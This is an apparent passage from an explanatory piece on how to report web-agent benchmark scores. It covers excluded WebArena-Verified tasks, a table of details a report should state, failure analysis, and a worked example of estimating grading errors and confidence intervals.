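*Web$hell* (2026) reports scores on 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified and explains that the Wikipedia data required for the other 23 couldn't be downloaded. This explanation is important because the missing tasks could change the score. An agent that passes 552 of the 789 tasks scores 70.0%, but its score over all 812 could be anywhere from 68.0% to 70.8%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it would pass.

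Most of the other details are just as quick to state:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the tasks, site images, evaluation code and model graders, with the date | To tell whether two scores are comparable |
| Excluded tasks and the reason | To recalculate the score over the full set |
| Step limit, number of attempts and any help from a person | Akkil and colleagues found that such differences hinder comparisons on WebVoyager |
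| Scores before and after corrections, with the rules for correcting | To see how much of a lead depends on the corrections |
| Whether every agent went through the corrected checks | To detect one-sided corrections |
| Results of reviewing passes and failures, with sample sizes | To estimate errors in both directions |
| Score of an agent that does nothing | To show how many passes require no work |
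| A confidence interval | To judge small differences between agents |

Dong and colleagues also recommend publishing complete trajectories, including screenshots and times, and giving a cause for every failure. The first step is to decide whether the fault lies with the task, the record of the run, the evaluation function or the agent. Only 122 of their 150 failures were clearly the agent's fault. Among those, the most common problem was repeating an action that had no effect. Dong and colleagues suggest that a program could flag many such runs by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen, but they haven't tested this yet, and a slow page could cause a false alarm.

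A good report might say that an agent passed 560 of 789 tasks, or 71.0%, with a 95% interval of 67.7% to 74.0%. It might add that reviewers read 50 passes and 50 failures without seeing the scores, and found that 2 of the passes and 5 of the failures were wrong. Over the whole benchmark, that suggests about 22 false passes and 23 false failures. These errors nearly cancel out, so 71% is a fair estimate for this agent, even though about 45 of the 789 verdicts are wrong.
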